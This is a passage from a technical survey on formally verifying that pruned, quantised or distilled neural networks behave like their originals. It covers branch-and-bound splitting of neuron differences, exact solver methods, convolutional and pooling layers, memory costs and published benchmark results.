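### Splitting neurons

A single cut along the diagonal would have settled the example, and splitting a neuron by the sign of its input makes that cut. Most leading verifiers for networks with many inputs refine their proofs this way, because the number of possible splits depends on the number of unstable neurons, not the number of pixels.

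To compare two networks, the verifier may have to split on neurons from both, and many of the splits nearly coincide. If a neuron computes 2x − 1 in the reference network and 2.01x − 1 in the candidate, the two switch on at x = 0.5 and x ≈ 0.4975. Splitting on both creates a region about 0.0025 wide that the verifier has to treat as a separate case. Such narrow regions also cause numerical trouble. Teuber and colleagues saw a linear programming solver return drastically different maxima for the same problem, depending on earlier queries. Their tool therefore uses exact fractions to check that a sub-problem is empty before discarding it.

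### Splitting on the sign of a difference

A verifier that tracks the difference between paired neurons can split on that difference instead. SABRE, a tool presented by Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026) in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, does this. It compares one network's outputs on two nearby inputs, rather than two networks' outputs on the same input, and tries to prove that a chosen output changes by no more than a set amount.

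Let D be the difference between two paired neurons before the ReLU, and suppose it lies between −1 and 1. NeuroDiff's sloping bounds, which SABRE also uses, place the difference after the ReLU between (D − 1)/2 and (D + 1)/2, a gap of 1 at every D. If we know the sign of D, the difference after the ReLU lies between 0 and D. The gap is then |D|, so the area between the bounds falls from 2 to 1. In a tiny network from the paper, splitting one neuron bounds the output difference between −0.15 and 0.15, while splitting the corresponding difference bounds it between −0.067 and 0.15.

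Some of the gap always remains. If D is 0.1, the difference after the ReLU can be anything from 0 to 0.1, depending on whether the two neurons are active. SABRE is incomplete because splitting every difference, unlike splitting every neuron, doesn't make both computations linear.

The order of the splits matters a great deal, and trying each one would take too long. SABRE estimates the benefit from the dual of its linear program, a second optimisation problem whose solutions all give valid bounds on the first. One pass from the output back to the input produces such a solution, and the resulting bound is a sum in which each neuron and each difference has its own terms. If a difference lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, its relaxation loosens the bound by

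(−l · u)/(u − l) × the influence of that difference on the output.

For example, a difference between −0.4 and 0.4 with an influence of 1 scores 0.2, while a difference between −0.1 and 0.9 with an influence of 2 scores 0.18. The second is a slightly worse choice to split, even though its range is wider and its influence larger. SABRE's full rule also counts the effect of a split on the bias terms and on the two individual neurons. It adapts a rule for splitting single neurons from *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, and it takes very little time because the verifier has already computed the numbers it needs.

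The rest of SABRE's search is ordinary branch and bound.

Fukuda and colleagues tested it on 817 problems, with time limits from seven minutes to two hours. The table shows how many problems the relaxation settled without splitting, and how many more were settled by each way of splitting.

| Network | Problems | No splitting | SABRE | Neurons, usual rule | Neurons, SABRE's dual | Differences at random |
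|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance | 230 | 42 | +67 | +12 | +9 | +44 |
| Digits, fully connected | 156 | 31 | +54 | +23 | +27 | +44 |
| Digits, convolutional | 156 | 23 | +27 | +6 | +8 | +11 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 158 | 10 | +23 | +28 | +31 | +8 |
| Traffic signs, convolutional | 117 | 9 | +33 | +24 | +23 | +9 |
| Total | 817 | 115 | +204 | +93 | +98 | +116 |

SABRE settled about twice as many additional problems as either version of neuron splitting. Even random differences did better than carefully chosen neurons on the first three networks. On the other two, the choice of difference mattered much more. SABRE still left 498 of the 817 problems unsettled.

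Neuron splitting settled more problems than SABRE only on CIFAR-10, and only when the two inputs were very close. With pixels allowed to differ by 1/256, it settled 16 problems and SABRE settled 5. At 3/256, SABRE settled 8 and neuron splitting 4. Fukuda and colleagues explain that small differences leave little for a difference split to tighten, and that the CIFAR-10 network has unusually many unstable neurons.

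SABRE's advantage over neuron splitting also grew as more inputs were allowed to change. On 45 problems in which an eighth of the inputs could change, SABRE settled 41 and neuron splitting 39 or 40. When all the inputs could change, SABRE settled 24 and neuron splitting 15 or 17. Between these two settings, the average number of unstable neurons rose from 17 to 406 out of 2,068.

Incompleteness probably had little effect on SABRE's results here. On the convolutional digit network, which has 9,518 neurons, SABRE needed an average of about 27 sub-problems for each problem it settled. A complete method would also run out of time long before splitting every unstable neuron. A verifier could switch to splitting neurons once splitting differences stops helping, which Fukuda and colleagues leave to future work.

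The rule for the difference between two ReLUs doesn't depend on where the difference comes from, so the same splits should work for two networks on one input. The CIFAR-10 result suggests the splits would help more with a heavily pruned copy than with a 16-bit copy, whose neurons barely differ from the originals, but SABRE's experiments don't test this.

### Exact methods and where they stopped

Researchers have also tried to eliminate false alarms by describing both networks exactly. None of their three main approaches scaled beyond small networks.

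Kleine Büning and colleagues wrote both networks as one mixed-integer program, with a yes-or-no variable for each unstable neuron. The solver searches for the largest violation of the claim, which also shows how serious a failure is. They used the same encoding to find how far equivalence extends around a sample, by searching for the smallest radius that contains a counterexample. Maximizing the radius at which the networks agree doesn't work, because the sample itself is a valid input at every radius, so the maximum has no limit. The program counts only violations of at least a small minimum size, so a separate proof has to confirm that the networks are equivalent just below the radius it finds.

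Their reference network classified 8-by-8-pixel digits and had hidden layers of 32 and 16 neurons. Finding the radius for top-1 equivalence took one to 30 minutes on a laptop. They also tried top-2 equivalence, a looser claim that only requires the reference network's class to be among the candidate's two highest. It needs more yes-or-no variables to sort the outputs, and after three hours the solver had often found only upper and lower limits on the radius.

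The radii reveal differences between networks that accuracy can't. They stayed roughly level with up to half the weights pruned, and were clearly smaller with 80% and 90% pruned. Among three distilled networks with 36 hidden neurons each, the one with three layers of 12 sometimes had a much smaller radius than those with one or two layers.

NNEquiv, the 2021 tool from Teuber and colleagues, uses star sets, which are zonotopes with extra linear constraints on their symbols. It works as follows:

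1. Push the input region through the reference network, and cut the set in two at each unstable neuron.
2. For each resulting piece, restrict the original input region to the inputs that led there.
3. Push that restricted region through the candidate, cutting again where necessary.
4. Both networks are now linear on each final piece, so a linear program can compare them exactly.

The number of pieces can grow exponentially. NNEquiv can reduce it by relaxing neurons and cutting only when the proof fails, but relaxation errors make some later neurons look unstable when they aren't. Teuber and colleagues call the resulting unnecessary cuts ghost splits. Only the first neuron that looks unstable is certain to be so, because the verifier has relaxed nothing before it. In their tests on nine pairs of networks, the total time depended heavily on when NNEquiv stopped cutting and started relaxing.

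| Strategy | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Cut at every unstable neuron | 54,390 |
| Relax everything, and cut at the first unstable neuron if the proof fails | 2,489 |
| The same, with smaller linear programs | 1,631 |
| Cut as deep as the hardest piece so far needed, then relax | 19,191 |
| Cut one level less than the previous piece needed, then relax | 1,553 |
| Cut exactly as deep as each piece needs (known in advance) | 635 |

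The last row relies on depths from an earlier run, so it isn't a usable method, but it shows that better guesses could more than halve the best practical time.

NNEquiv and the mixed-integer program suit different networks. On four pairs of collision-avoidance networks, which have five inputs, NNEquiv took between 85 and 327 seconds, while the mixed-integer program timed out on three. On five pairs of digit networks with 64 inputs, the mixed-integer program was faster on four, in one case taking 4 seconds when NNEquiv took 95. Neither method works well on ordinary digit images of 784 pixels, on which NNEquiv proved nothing in the later comparison with VeryDiff.

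The remaining approach uses an SMT solver, a general-purpose program that decides whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions can all hold at once. *On Neural Network Equivalence Checking using SMT Solvers* (Eleftheriadis, Kekatos and colleagues, 2022) encodes two networks and the negation of the claim that they are equivalent as conditions for the solver Z3. Any solution that satisfies all the conditions is a counterexample, and if there is none, the networks are equivalent.

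Z3 found counterexamples quickly. On five pairs of digit networks with different layouts, it refuted 19 of 20 claims within two minutes each and ran out of memory on the other. Proofs were much harder. Z3 could prove that a network is equivalent to an identical copy, even with 5.6 million parameters, but very small changes to the copy could make the proof fail. Eleftheriadis and colleagues took a digit network with 10 hidden neurons and 7,960 parameters and changed one parameter. Z3 proved in 30 seconds that the outputs stayed within a loose tolerance, but it couldn't prove Top-1 equivalence in ten minutes. When they changed two parameters, Z3 completed no proofs.

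Differential verification would probably make the tolerance claims easy to prove. Almost all of the 7,960 parameters are weights from a pixel to a hidden neuron, and the changes were no larger than 0.1. No pixel exceeds 1, so each such change moves one hidden neuron by at most 0.1 and each output by at most 0.1 times the size of the weight connecting them. Z3 doesn't use these bounds and has to analyze both networks in full.

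### Using one tool to refute and another to prove

A tool that is good at proofs may be poor at finding counterexamples. In the earlier comparison, VeryDiff proved more of the digit claims than α,β-CROWN but refuted fewer, and Teuber and colleagues suspect that α,β-CROWN refuted more because of its attacks. The attacks gave no advantage on the collision-avoidance networks, probably because those networks have only five inputs, so halving the input region a few times leads to a counterexample anyway.

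The two tools therefore complement each other on networks with many inputs. VeryDiff alone settled 414 of the digit claims. Running both would settle at least 462, because α,β-CROWN's 110 refutations can't overlap with VeryDiff's 352 proofs. Giving each tool its full two minutes would double the time limit, but most of the benefit probably comes from the attack, which can run first and stop early, leaving VeryDiff only the claims it doesn't refute. Teuber and colleagues also suggest building differential bounds into general verifiers such as Marabou, so that one tool would have both the tighter bounds and the ability to split neurons.

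## How convolutional layers enter the calculation and what they cost

A convolution is a matrix multiplication, so the proofs for fully connected networks also work for convolutional ones. However, the number of neurons makes these proofs difficult to carry out.

### A convolution as a matrix

Suppose a filter has the weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ and the input has five values. The filter fits at three positions, and each position gives one row of the matrix:

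| | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | x₄ | x₅ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output 1 | w₁ | w₂ | w₃ | 0 | 0 |
| Output 2 | 0 | w₁ | w₂ | w₃ | 0 |
| Output 3 | 0 | 0 | w₁ | w₂ | w₃ |

Every row contains the same three weights, shifted one place to the right from the row above, plus the same bias. Many networks add a zero at each end of the input (zero-padding) so that the output has as many values as the input. This adds a top row that starts with w₂ and w₃ and a bottom row that ends with w₁ and w₂. If the filter moves two steps at a time, we delete every other row.

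In the joint linear program, each row of a convolutional layer's matrix becomes one equation. In differential verification, the rule for linear layers uses the first network's matrix and the difference between the two networks' matrices. The difference between two convolution matrices is also a convolution matrix, so both parts of the rule are convolutions.

For example, suppose the reference network's filter is (0.5, −1, 0.1) and pruning removes the last weight. The difference between the filters is (0, 0, 0.1), so the three outputs differ by 0.1x₃, 0.1x₄ and 0.1x₅. If the inputs lie between 0 and 1, each difference is between 0 and 0.1. Computing each network's output range separately and then subtracting would only show that each difference is between −1.5 and 1.6.

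Pruning one weight changed all three outputs here, whereas in a fully connected layer it would change only one neuron. In a layer that covers a 32×32 image, a single filter weight can affect 1,024 neurons.

### Counting the numbers

A 32×32 colour image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values. A convolutional layer that applies 32 filters of 3×3 pixels to this image, with zero-padding, has 32 × 32 × 32 = 32,768 neurons. Each neuron reads a 3×3 patch in three colours, or 27 values.

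A zonotope for this layer needs one coefficient for each pair of neuron and symbol. A symbol's coefficients across all neurons form a generator. If every input can vary, the zonotope starts with 3,072 generators, and each unstable neuron adds another. The table assumes that 20% of the neurons are unstable, about the share Fukuda and colleagues found in the tests where all the inputs could vary.

| What the verifier stores | Numbers |
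|---|---|
| The filters and biases | 896 |
| The matrix, nonzero entries only | at most 884,736 |
| The matrix, including zeros | 101 million |
| One network's zonotope before the ReLUs | 101 million |
| One network's zonotope after the ReLUs | 315 million |
| Both zonotopes and the differential zonotope | up to 1.4 billion |

The 315 million numbers come from 3,072 + 6,554 generators, each with one number for each of the 32,768 neurons. The differential zonotope can be larger than the other two combined, because the difference may depend on both networks' error symbols and its own. If the same neurons are unstable in both networks, it can have 3,072 + 3 × 6,554 = 22,734 generators, or about 745 million numbers. At four bytes per number, all three zonotopes take up to 5.5 gigabytes. After another layer of the same size, with the same share of unstable neurons, they can take almost 10 gigabytes.

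Bounds written directly in terms of the inputs don't grow in this way. SimCert, the tool by Li and colleagues that gives guarantees for most inputs, describes each layer with eight matrices, each with one row per neuron and one column per input. The matrices hold upper and lower bounds on the neurons and on the differences, before and after the ReLU. For our layer, that is 805 million numbers, regardless of how many neurons are unstable. But errors from unstable neurons go into constants and slopes, so later layers can't cancel them.

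These counts include zeros, which make up most of the coefficients early in the network. An input value affects at most nine positions in each of the 32 channels, or 288 neurons. After two such layers it affects up to 800 neurons, and after five up to 3,872. A verifier that stored only nonzero coefficients would need at most 884,736 numbers before the first ReLUs instead of 101 million. The saving shrinks with depth and disappears at the first fully connected layer, where every neuron can depend on every input.

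Small regions help for the same reason. If only 24 input values can vary, they affect at most 24 × 288 = 6,912 neurons in the first layer. The other 25,856 have fixed values, so they can't be unstable. In a fully connected layer, the same 24 inputs could affect every neuron.

### The size of the joint linear program

A linear program needs far less memory, because solvers store only nonzero coefficients. For two networks that each have this layer, the program's variables are the 3,072 shared inputs and, for each network, the 32,768 values before the ReLUs and the 32,768 after them, for a total of 134,144.

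The constraints for each network are:

- 32,768 equations for the convolution
- 19,662 inequalities for the 6,554 unstable neurons, three each
- 26,214 equations for the other neurons

Together the two networks have 157,288 constraints but only about two million nonzero coefficients. Each fully connected CIFAR-10 network in the earlier experiments has 0.8 to 0.9 million weights in about 1,400 neurons, so it contributes almost as many coefficients as our convolutional layer, which has 32,768 neurons.

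A second layer of 32 filters takes much more computation, because each of its neurons reads a 3×3 patch in 32 channels, or 288 values, which adds 9.4 million coefficients per network. The solver's running time usually grows faster than the size of the program. An exact mixed-integer version would need a yes-or-no variable for each unstable neuron, which means 13,108 for the first layer alone.

### Max-pooling

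Many convolutional networks shrink their layers by pooling, which replaces each small group of neighbouring values with one number. Max-pooling, which keeps the largest value, isn't linear, so it needs its own relaxation. According to *CAPM* (2024), which presents a method for verifying networks with max-pooling, several earlier verifiers have no theory for max-pooling, and others bound it imprecisely.

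Baninajjar and colleagues include max-pooling in their linear program. For a pool of p values x₁ to xₚ with lower bounds l₁ to lₚ, they describe the output y with p + 1 inequalities:

- y ≥ xⱼ for each of the p values
- y ≤ (x₁ + … + xₚ) − (l₁ + … + lₚ) + the largest lⱼ

The upper bound is valid because y equals one of the values, and each of the others is at least its own lower bound.

But it can be very loose. With four values between 0 and 1, it becomes y ≤ x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄, which allows y to be 4 when all four are 1. Adding the constraint y ≤ 1, which follows from the ranges, fixes this case. The bound can also be loose when one value is always the largest. If x₁ is between 2 and 3 and x₂ is between 0 and 1, the maximum is always x₁, but the inequality allows y to be as large as x₁ + x₂. The verifier should replace such a pool with the equation y = x₁, just as it replaces a ReLU that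 is always active with an equation.

Later work has improved the bounds for single networks. *Towards General Robustness Verification of MaxPool-based Convolutional Neural Networks* (2024) presents MaxLin, a method designed to give the tightest bounds over a block of the network instead of at each neuron. The tests cover convolutional networks with four to eight layers.

When we compare two networks, pooling causes the same problem as ReLUs. If the linear program relaxes each network's pool separately, it can give two identical pools different outputs. If all four inputs are ¼, each output can be anywhere from ¼ to 1, even with the extra constraint, so the outputs can differ by ¾.

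A rule for the difference between two maxima would prevent this. Let x₁ to xₚ be the reference network's values, y₁ to yₚ the candidate's, and dⱼ = xⱼ − yⱼ. If xₖ is the reference network's largest value, the candidate's maximum is at least yₖ, so the difference between the maxima is at most xₖ − yₖ = dₖ. Swapping the networks gives the lower bound. The difference between the maxima therefore lies between the smallest and the largest dⱼ.

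For example, if the reference network's values are 1.0 and 0.9 and the candidate's are 0.8 and 1.1, the values differ by 0.2 and −0.2. The maxima, 1.0 and 1.1, differ by −0.1. If the two pools are identical, every dⱼ is zero, so the rule gives exactly zero.

The rule for paired ReLUs is a special case, because a ReLU is the maximum of its input and a constant 0 that both networks share. For each network, the verifier either can determine which of the p values is largest or can't, which gives (p + 1)² combinations for the pair. A ReLU compares two values and so has nine combinations, while a pool of four has 25.

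The difference has an exact linear form whenever the verifier can determine which value is largest in each network. It is dₖ if value k is largest in both networks, and xₖ − yⱼ if value k is largest in the reference network and value j is largest in the candidate. When the verifier can't determine this, it has to relax the difference.

A tool without a rule for max pooling can build it from ReLUs, since max(a, b) = a + ReLU(b − a). A pool of four values takes three such steps, so pooling our layer in 2×2 groups would add 8,192 × 3 = 24,576 ReLUs per network, many of which could be unstable. If the network applies its ordinary ReLUs before pooling, we can pool first and apply them afterwards without changing the result. This reduces the number of ordinary ReLUs from 32,768 to 8,192.

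### Average pooling, batch normalisation and shortcuts

Average pooling is linear and has the same weights in both networks, so it adds no error. If four values differ by 0.1, −0.1, 0 and 0 between the networks, their averages are equal. This is a reason to prefer average pooling in networks that will be compared by proof, as long as it doesn't reduce accuracy too much.

After training, batch normalisation subtracts a fixed mean from each channel, divides by a fixed standard deviation, multiplies by a learned scale and adds a learned shift. These steps are linear, so if the normalisation comes directly after a convolution, we can fold it into the filter and bias. For example, suppose the filter is (1, −2, 1) with bias 0.5, and the normalisation has mean −0.2, standard deviation 0.5, scale 1 and shift 0.1. Dividing by 0.5 doubles the filter to (2, −4, 2), and the folded bias is 2 × (0.5 +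 0.2) + 0.1 = 1.5.

Both networks need this step before the comparison, because identical filters may differ after folding. Retraining a pruned network usually changes its means and standard deviations. If the candidate's standard deviation is 0.4, its folded filter is (2.5, −5, 2.5), and the verifier has to account for a difference in every weight.

Residual connections, the shortcuts in networks such as ResNet4, add a block's input to its output. A linear program encodes this with one equation per neuron. With differential zonotopes, the verifier adds the differences for the block's input and output symbol by symbol, so errors they share can cancel. It must keep the zonotopes from the start of the block until the addition, so shortcuts increase peak memory.

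### Removing whole filters

Engineers often prune convolutional networks by removing whole filters, because this makes the layers smaller without requiring special hardware for sparse matrices. In our layer, removing one filter removes a channel of 1,024 neurons, along with nine weights from every filter in the next layer.

The joint linear program needs no adjustment and has fewer variables for the candidate. For differential verification, we pad the candidate with an empty channel where the removed one was, as with single neurons, so the difference is the reference network's output for that channel.

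The next layer combines nine of these differences at every position. If the removed channel's outputs lie between 0 and 0.2 and the nine weights are all 0.1, each affected neuron changes by up to 9 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.18. The effects of removing several filters add up, though they may partly cancel if the weights have opposite signs.

Setting a filter and its bias to zero doesn't remove the channel if batch normalisation follows, because the normalisation still acts on the zeros. With the numbers above, the next layer receives 2 × (0 + 0.2) + 0.1 = 0.5 at every position. The channel therefore has to be zero after folding. In a residual block, removing the filter makes only the block's own contribution zero, and the shortcut still carries its values.

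### What existing tools support

| Tool | Convolution | Max-pooling | Compares two different networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint linear program | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| NeuroDiff | Left to future work | No | Yes |
| VeryDiff | Only as an ordinary matrix | Only through ReLUs | Yes |
| SimCert | Only as an ordinary matrix | Only through ReLUs | Yes |
| SABRE | Yes | Not in its test networks | No, one network on two inputs |
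| NNV3 | Yes | Yes | No |

Baninajjar and colleagues' program also handles zero-padding, flattening and reordering of values. Of the methods in the table designed to compare two networks, it is the only one with published results for convolutional networks.

The entries for VeryDiff and SimCert describe what their published rules allow. Teuber and colleagues define rules for linear layers and ReLUs, and note that many other feed-forward networks can be converted into this form. The conversion is sound for convolutions, but the second layer of 32 filters, written as an ordinary matrix, would have 32,768² entries (about 1.1 billion), more than 99% of them zero.

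SABRE is the best evidence that tracking differences works for convolutional layers. Its convolutional test networks each have two convolutional and two fully connected layers, with 4,862 to 9,518 neurons. On the largest, a handwritten-digit network, the first relaxation took about 57 seconds on average, compared with 5.5 seconds on a fully connected digit network with 1,034 neurons, so time grew roughly in proportion to the number of neurons. SABRE compares two runs of one network, so the weights are identical. Comparing two networks would add the term for the weight difference, which takes one more convolution per convolutional layer.

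General verifiers such as α,β-CROWN already support convolutions, so they can compare two merged convolutional networks, though without tracking the differences between paired neurons.

*NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) describes ModelStar, which offers an indirect way to check quantised copies. ModelStar proves that a network classifies an image correctly even if its weights change within given limits. If the limits cover the rounding error, the proof also applies to the quantised copy. ModelStar supports fully connected and two-dimensional convolutional layers, but the paper tests it on a fully connected digit network. With changes of up to 0.2% of one layer's weight range, about the rounding error of 8-bit storage, it proved that the network classifies 69 of 100 images correctly, while an earlier method proved this for 13.

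ModelStar needs a symbol for each weight that can change, so weight sharing should help it on convolutional layers. Our layer has 864 weights, while the digit network's first layer has about 800,000. But ModelStar slows down a lot when several layers or wide layers change, as they do when we quantise a whole network. It also doesn't model the integer arithmetic of a fully quantised network.

### Reducing the cost

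A verifier can avoid writing out the matrix by treating each generator as a small image and applying the filters to it directly. For our layer this takes at most 884,736 multiplications per generator instead of 101 million. The result is the same, but the generators still take up as much memory.

NNV3 stores its sets in this form as ImageStars, which are star sets like those in NNEquiv, but with images as their centre and generators. They are more precise than zonotopes because their constraints can record which side of a split an input is on. Finding a neuron's exact range then takes longer, because it requires linear programs instead of a simple sum. The difference between two networks could also be stored in this form, but NNV3 doesn't do this.

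Backward bound propagation avoids storing generators for the whole layer. It starts from one quantity, such as the relative margin, and works back towards the input, keeping one coefficient per neuron at each layer. Nine rival classes give nine margins, so our layer needs 9 × 32,768 = 294,912 coefficients per network. Each backward step through a convolution is itself a convolution, which graphics processors compute quickly. At the shared input, the verifier adds the two networks' coefficients, and those of similar size and opposite sign cancel.

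Backward propagation also needs the range of every neuron that might be unstable. Finding these ranges precisely takes a separate backward pass for each neuron. The verifier can run these passes in batches, which saves memory but takes longer. Alternatively, it can find the ranges with interval arithmetic, which is fast but makes more neurons look unstable. Backward methods also replace the triangle relaxation with the looser relaxation that has a single lower line.

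SABRE already works backwards through differences when it chooses which difference to split. It keeps three sets of coefficients, one for each run and one for the differences between them. For two networks, the calculation would also have to multiply the difference coefficients by the difference in weights and add the result to the second network's coefficients. Working backwards through differences seems a promising way to combine differential verification with large convolutional layers, but none of the tools above does it for two networks.

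The verifier can save memory by merging generators, which replaces many error symbols with a single range for each neuron. Merging all the error symbols in our three zonotopes would leave about 101 million coefficients in each, reducing the total from 1.4 billion to 302 million. But the result would be less precise, because the merged errors can no longer cancel in later layers.

A tool short of memory could merge error symbols in the two ordinary zonotopes before merging any in the differential zonotope. When the two networks' weights are close, rough ranges for the candidate's own values are enough, but extra error in the differential zonotope is multiplied by the full weights at every layer. The wider ranges in the ordinary zonotopes would still make some additional neurons unstable.

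## Which convolutional networks have been compared so far

Two of the methods described so far have produced proofs about pairs of convolutional networks: the joint linear program of Baninajjar and colleagues, and CoMPAQt, Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen's tool for computing a safe threshold for a quantised copy. The neuron counts in the table are estimates from the published layer sizes, and a dash marks results reported without a figure.

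| Study | Networks | Claim | Neurons | Region | Share proved | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baninajjar and colleagues | Heartbeats (ECG): 320 inputs, 1 convolutional layer, 1 dense layer | Margin preservation | About 800 | δ up to 0.4 | Plotted only; falls as δ grows | – |
| Baninajjar and colleagues | Seizures (EEG): 2,048 inputs, 2 convolutional layers with max-pooling, 1 dense layer | Margin preservation | Up to about 9,800 | δ up to 0.002 | Plotted only; falls as δ grows | – |
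| Baninajjar and colleagues | MNIST: 784 inputs, 2 convolutional layers, 5 dense layers | Margin preservation | 1,280 plus the convolutional layers | δ = 0.001 | Plotted only | – |
| Baninajjar and colleagues | CIFAR-10: 3,072 inputs, 4 convolutional layers, 5 dense layers | Margin preservation | 1,280 plus the convolutional layers | δ = 0.001 | Plotted only | – |
| Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen | Income and credit default: 14 and 23 inputs, 2 convolutional layers, 1 dense layer | Same class above a threshold | – | Every possible input | 59.6–99.9% of test inputs | 0.9–1.5 hours per class |
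| Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen | MNIST: 784 inputs, 2 convolutional layers, 1 dense layer | Same class above a threshold | – | Every possible input | 15.0–99.6% of test inputs | 0.8–1.5 hours per class |

SimCert isn't in the table because Li and colleagues tested it only on fully connected (dense) networks. SABRE isn't either, because its convolutional benchmarks compare two inputs fed to one network rather than two networks.

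### Heartbeats and seizures

The heartbeat networks have three filters of 64 weights each and a dense layer of 40 neurons. If the filters move one step at a time without zero-padding, each filter produces 257 outputs, so the convolutional layer has 771 neurons and the whole network has 811.

The other medical networks detect epileptic seizures in electroencephalograms (EEGs), recordings of the brain's electrical activity. Each of the 23 patients has their own network. The first convolutional layer has three filters of 100 weights, the second has five filters of 200, and the last layer is a dense layer of 40 neurons. With the same assumptions, the first layer has 1,949 × 3 = 5,847 neurons. If max-pooling then halves the length of the signal, the second has 775 × 5 = 3,875, and the total including the dense layer is 9,762. Larger pools would make the second layer smaller.

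Baninajjar and colleagues compared each patient's network with pruned, quantised and distilled copies, and with a sparse copy made by their VNN method. The table gives the average accuracy across patients.

| Network | EEG | ECG |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 85.7% | 92.2% |
| Pruned | 84.1% | 90.7% |
| VNN | 82.5% | 92.0% |
| 16-bit floating point | 85.7% | 92.2% |
| 16-bit integer | 81.6% | 91.9% |
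| 8-bit integer | 80.9% | 91.8% |
| 4-bit integer | 85.1% | 90.9% |

The distilled ECG networks had average accuracies between 89.1% and 91.9%, depending on the distillation temperature. Accuracy varied more between patients than between versions of the network. For the original EEG networks, the standard deviation across patients was about 15 percentage points. The 4-bit EEG copies were more accurate on average than the 8-bit ones, so the number of bits is a poor guide to a copy's accuracy.

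For each patient, the researchers measured how often they could prove that the copy's margins were at least as large as the original's throughout the region, and how often they could prove the reverse. For pruned and quantised copies, they proved more often that the original's margins were at least as large, in both tasks. For VNN copies, they proved each direction about equally often. The distilled copies did worse than the originals on EEGs but better on ECGs.

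These results suggest that it is easier to prove a distilled copy is at least as good as the original network than to prove the same of a pruned or quantised copy. But the proofs are about margin preservation, which depends on the scale of the logits, so the results don't show which copies make new errors.

### Why the proved share falls as the region grows

In both medical tasks, the researchers could prove fewer claims as δ increased. They say the larger region may contain inputs where the other network actually has the larger margin, or the relaxation may have become looser. Their experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

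Some decline is unavoidable as δ grows. The larger region contains the smaller one, so any claim that is false in the smaller region is also false in the larger one. Even a perfect verifier therefore could not prove more claims at a larger δ.

With two classes, we can measure part of the effect. On any single input, at least one network has a margin as large as the other's, so at δ = 0 the shares for the two directions add up to 100%, or slightly more if there are ties. Suppose that at some larger δ they are 45% and 25%. Neither direction has a proof for the remaining 30% of samples. We can search the region around each of these samples for one input where the original has the larger margin and another where the copy does. If we find both, neither claim is true, so the relaxation didn't cause the proofs to fail. If the search succeeds for 20% of all samples, the relaxation can explain the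 missing proofs for at most 10%. Baninajjar and colleagues don't report such a search, but it needs only ordinary runs of the two networks.

The largest δ was 200 times smaller for EEGs than for ECGs, partly because the EEG networks have 2,048 inputs and the ECG networks have 320. Suppose the relative margin is 0.05 at the sample, and moving any one input by a small amount changes the margin by 0.01 times that amount. If every input moves by δ in the worst direction, the relative margin of an ECG network falls by 320 × 0.01 × δ = 3.2δ and reaches zero at δ ≈ 0.016. The relative margin of an EEG network falls by 20.48δ and reaches zero at δ ≈ 0.0024, which is 6.4 times smaller.

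The rest of the gap must have other causes. The two kinds of recording may be on different scales, and the EEG networks also have a second convolutional layer and max-pooling, whose relaxation can be very loose. The researchers write that they considered the networks' width and depth when they chose δ, so its values probably reflect what the method could handle and may have little to do with the amount of sensor noise.

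### Digits and photographs

The convolutional image networks appear only in the paper's appendix. The MNIST network has two convolutional layers followed by five 256-neuron dense layers, and the CIFAR-10 network has two more convolutional layers. The appendix plots the proved shares at δ = 0.001, with only the comment that different kinds of copy show distinct patterns. It also plots the bounds from joint and separate analysis at δ = 0.01, but the table that measures how much joint analysis narrows the bounds covers only fully connected networks.

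A δ of 0.001 is tiny for an image. If brightness runs from 0 to 1 in 255 steps, one step is about 0.0039, so δ is roughly a quarter of a step. The region around a stored 8-bit image therefore contains no other 8-bit image, and a proof there covers only small numerical disturbances after the image is loaded. At δ = 0.01, each pixel can move by up to two steps.

### Quantised networks over every possible input

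CoMPAQt avoids the problem of small regions because its thresholds hold for every possible input. The remaining question is how many real inputs are above them. The table shows the results for convolutional networks quantised after training, with number ranges wide enough to avoid clipping.

| | Income | Credit default | Digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test inputs where the 8-bit copy agrees with the original | 97.0% | 99.5% | 99.0% |
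| Test inputs above the 8-bit threshold | 59.6% | 75.3% | 15.0% |
| Test inputs above the 12-bit threshold | 96.6% | 98.7% | 94.9% |
| Test inputs above the 16-bit threshold | 99.8% | 99.9% | 99.6% |
| Cost reduction from adaptive refinement, starting at 8 bits | 4.5 times | 5.7 times | 3.0 times |
| Cost reduction from adaptive refinement, starting at 12 bits | 3.7 times | 3.9 times | 3.6 times |

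These shares are close to those for the fully connected networks with two layers of 50 neurons. On digits, the convolutional network did slightly better, with 94.9% of test images above its 12-bit threshold, compared with 91.0% for the fully connected network. Its 8-bit threshold was 6.80, against 1.85 for the fully connected network, but about the same share of images exceeded each network's threshold. The convolutional network's leads must therefore also be larger, so thresholds from different networks aren't comparable.

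Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen also tested quantisation-aware training, which simulates the rounding while the network learns. For the 8-bit convolutional networks, it raised the share of inputs above the threshold from 59.6% to 81.4% on income and from 75.3% to 95.5% on credit default. For the fully connected income network, the share rose only from 64.1% to 66.1%. There are too few networks to tell whether convolution explains the difference, but anyone who controls the training could try quantisation-aware training before attempting a proof.

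The researchers then corrupted the test digits with snow, blur, noise and image compression. Adaptive refinement on the convolutional network took about as much computation as on clean digits, so the corrupted images didn't fall below the thresholds much more often.

In six of the nine combinations of task and precision in the table, the average computing time per class reached the 1.5-hour limit on a machine with two 64-core processors. A longer run might therefore give lower thresholds and let more inputs pass.

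The researchers acknowledge that the networks may seem small, but point out that the proof has to cover every possible input. Of the three networks, only the digit network resembles an ordinary use of convolution. The income data, for example, has 14 columns, such as age and occupation, and a filter that moves across them treats neighbouring columns as if they were neighbouring pixels.

### How far verifiers get with one network

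The verification competition is useful for comparison because its organisers publish the size of every network. The table shows some of the convolutional benchmarks in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, with the average time allowed per query.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs that can vary | Time per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine maintenance (Collins RUL) | 60,000–262,000 | 400–800 | 6 minutes |
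| Metaroom | 0.5–7.4 million | 5,376 | 3.5 minutes |
| CIFAR-100, residual networks | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 seconds |
| TinyImageNet, residual network | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 100 seconds |
| VGG-16 | 138 million | Up to 150,528 | 20 minutes |

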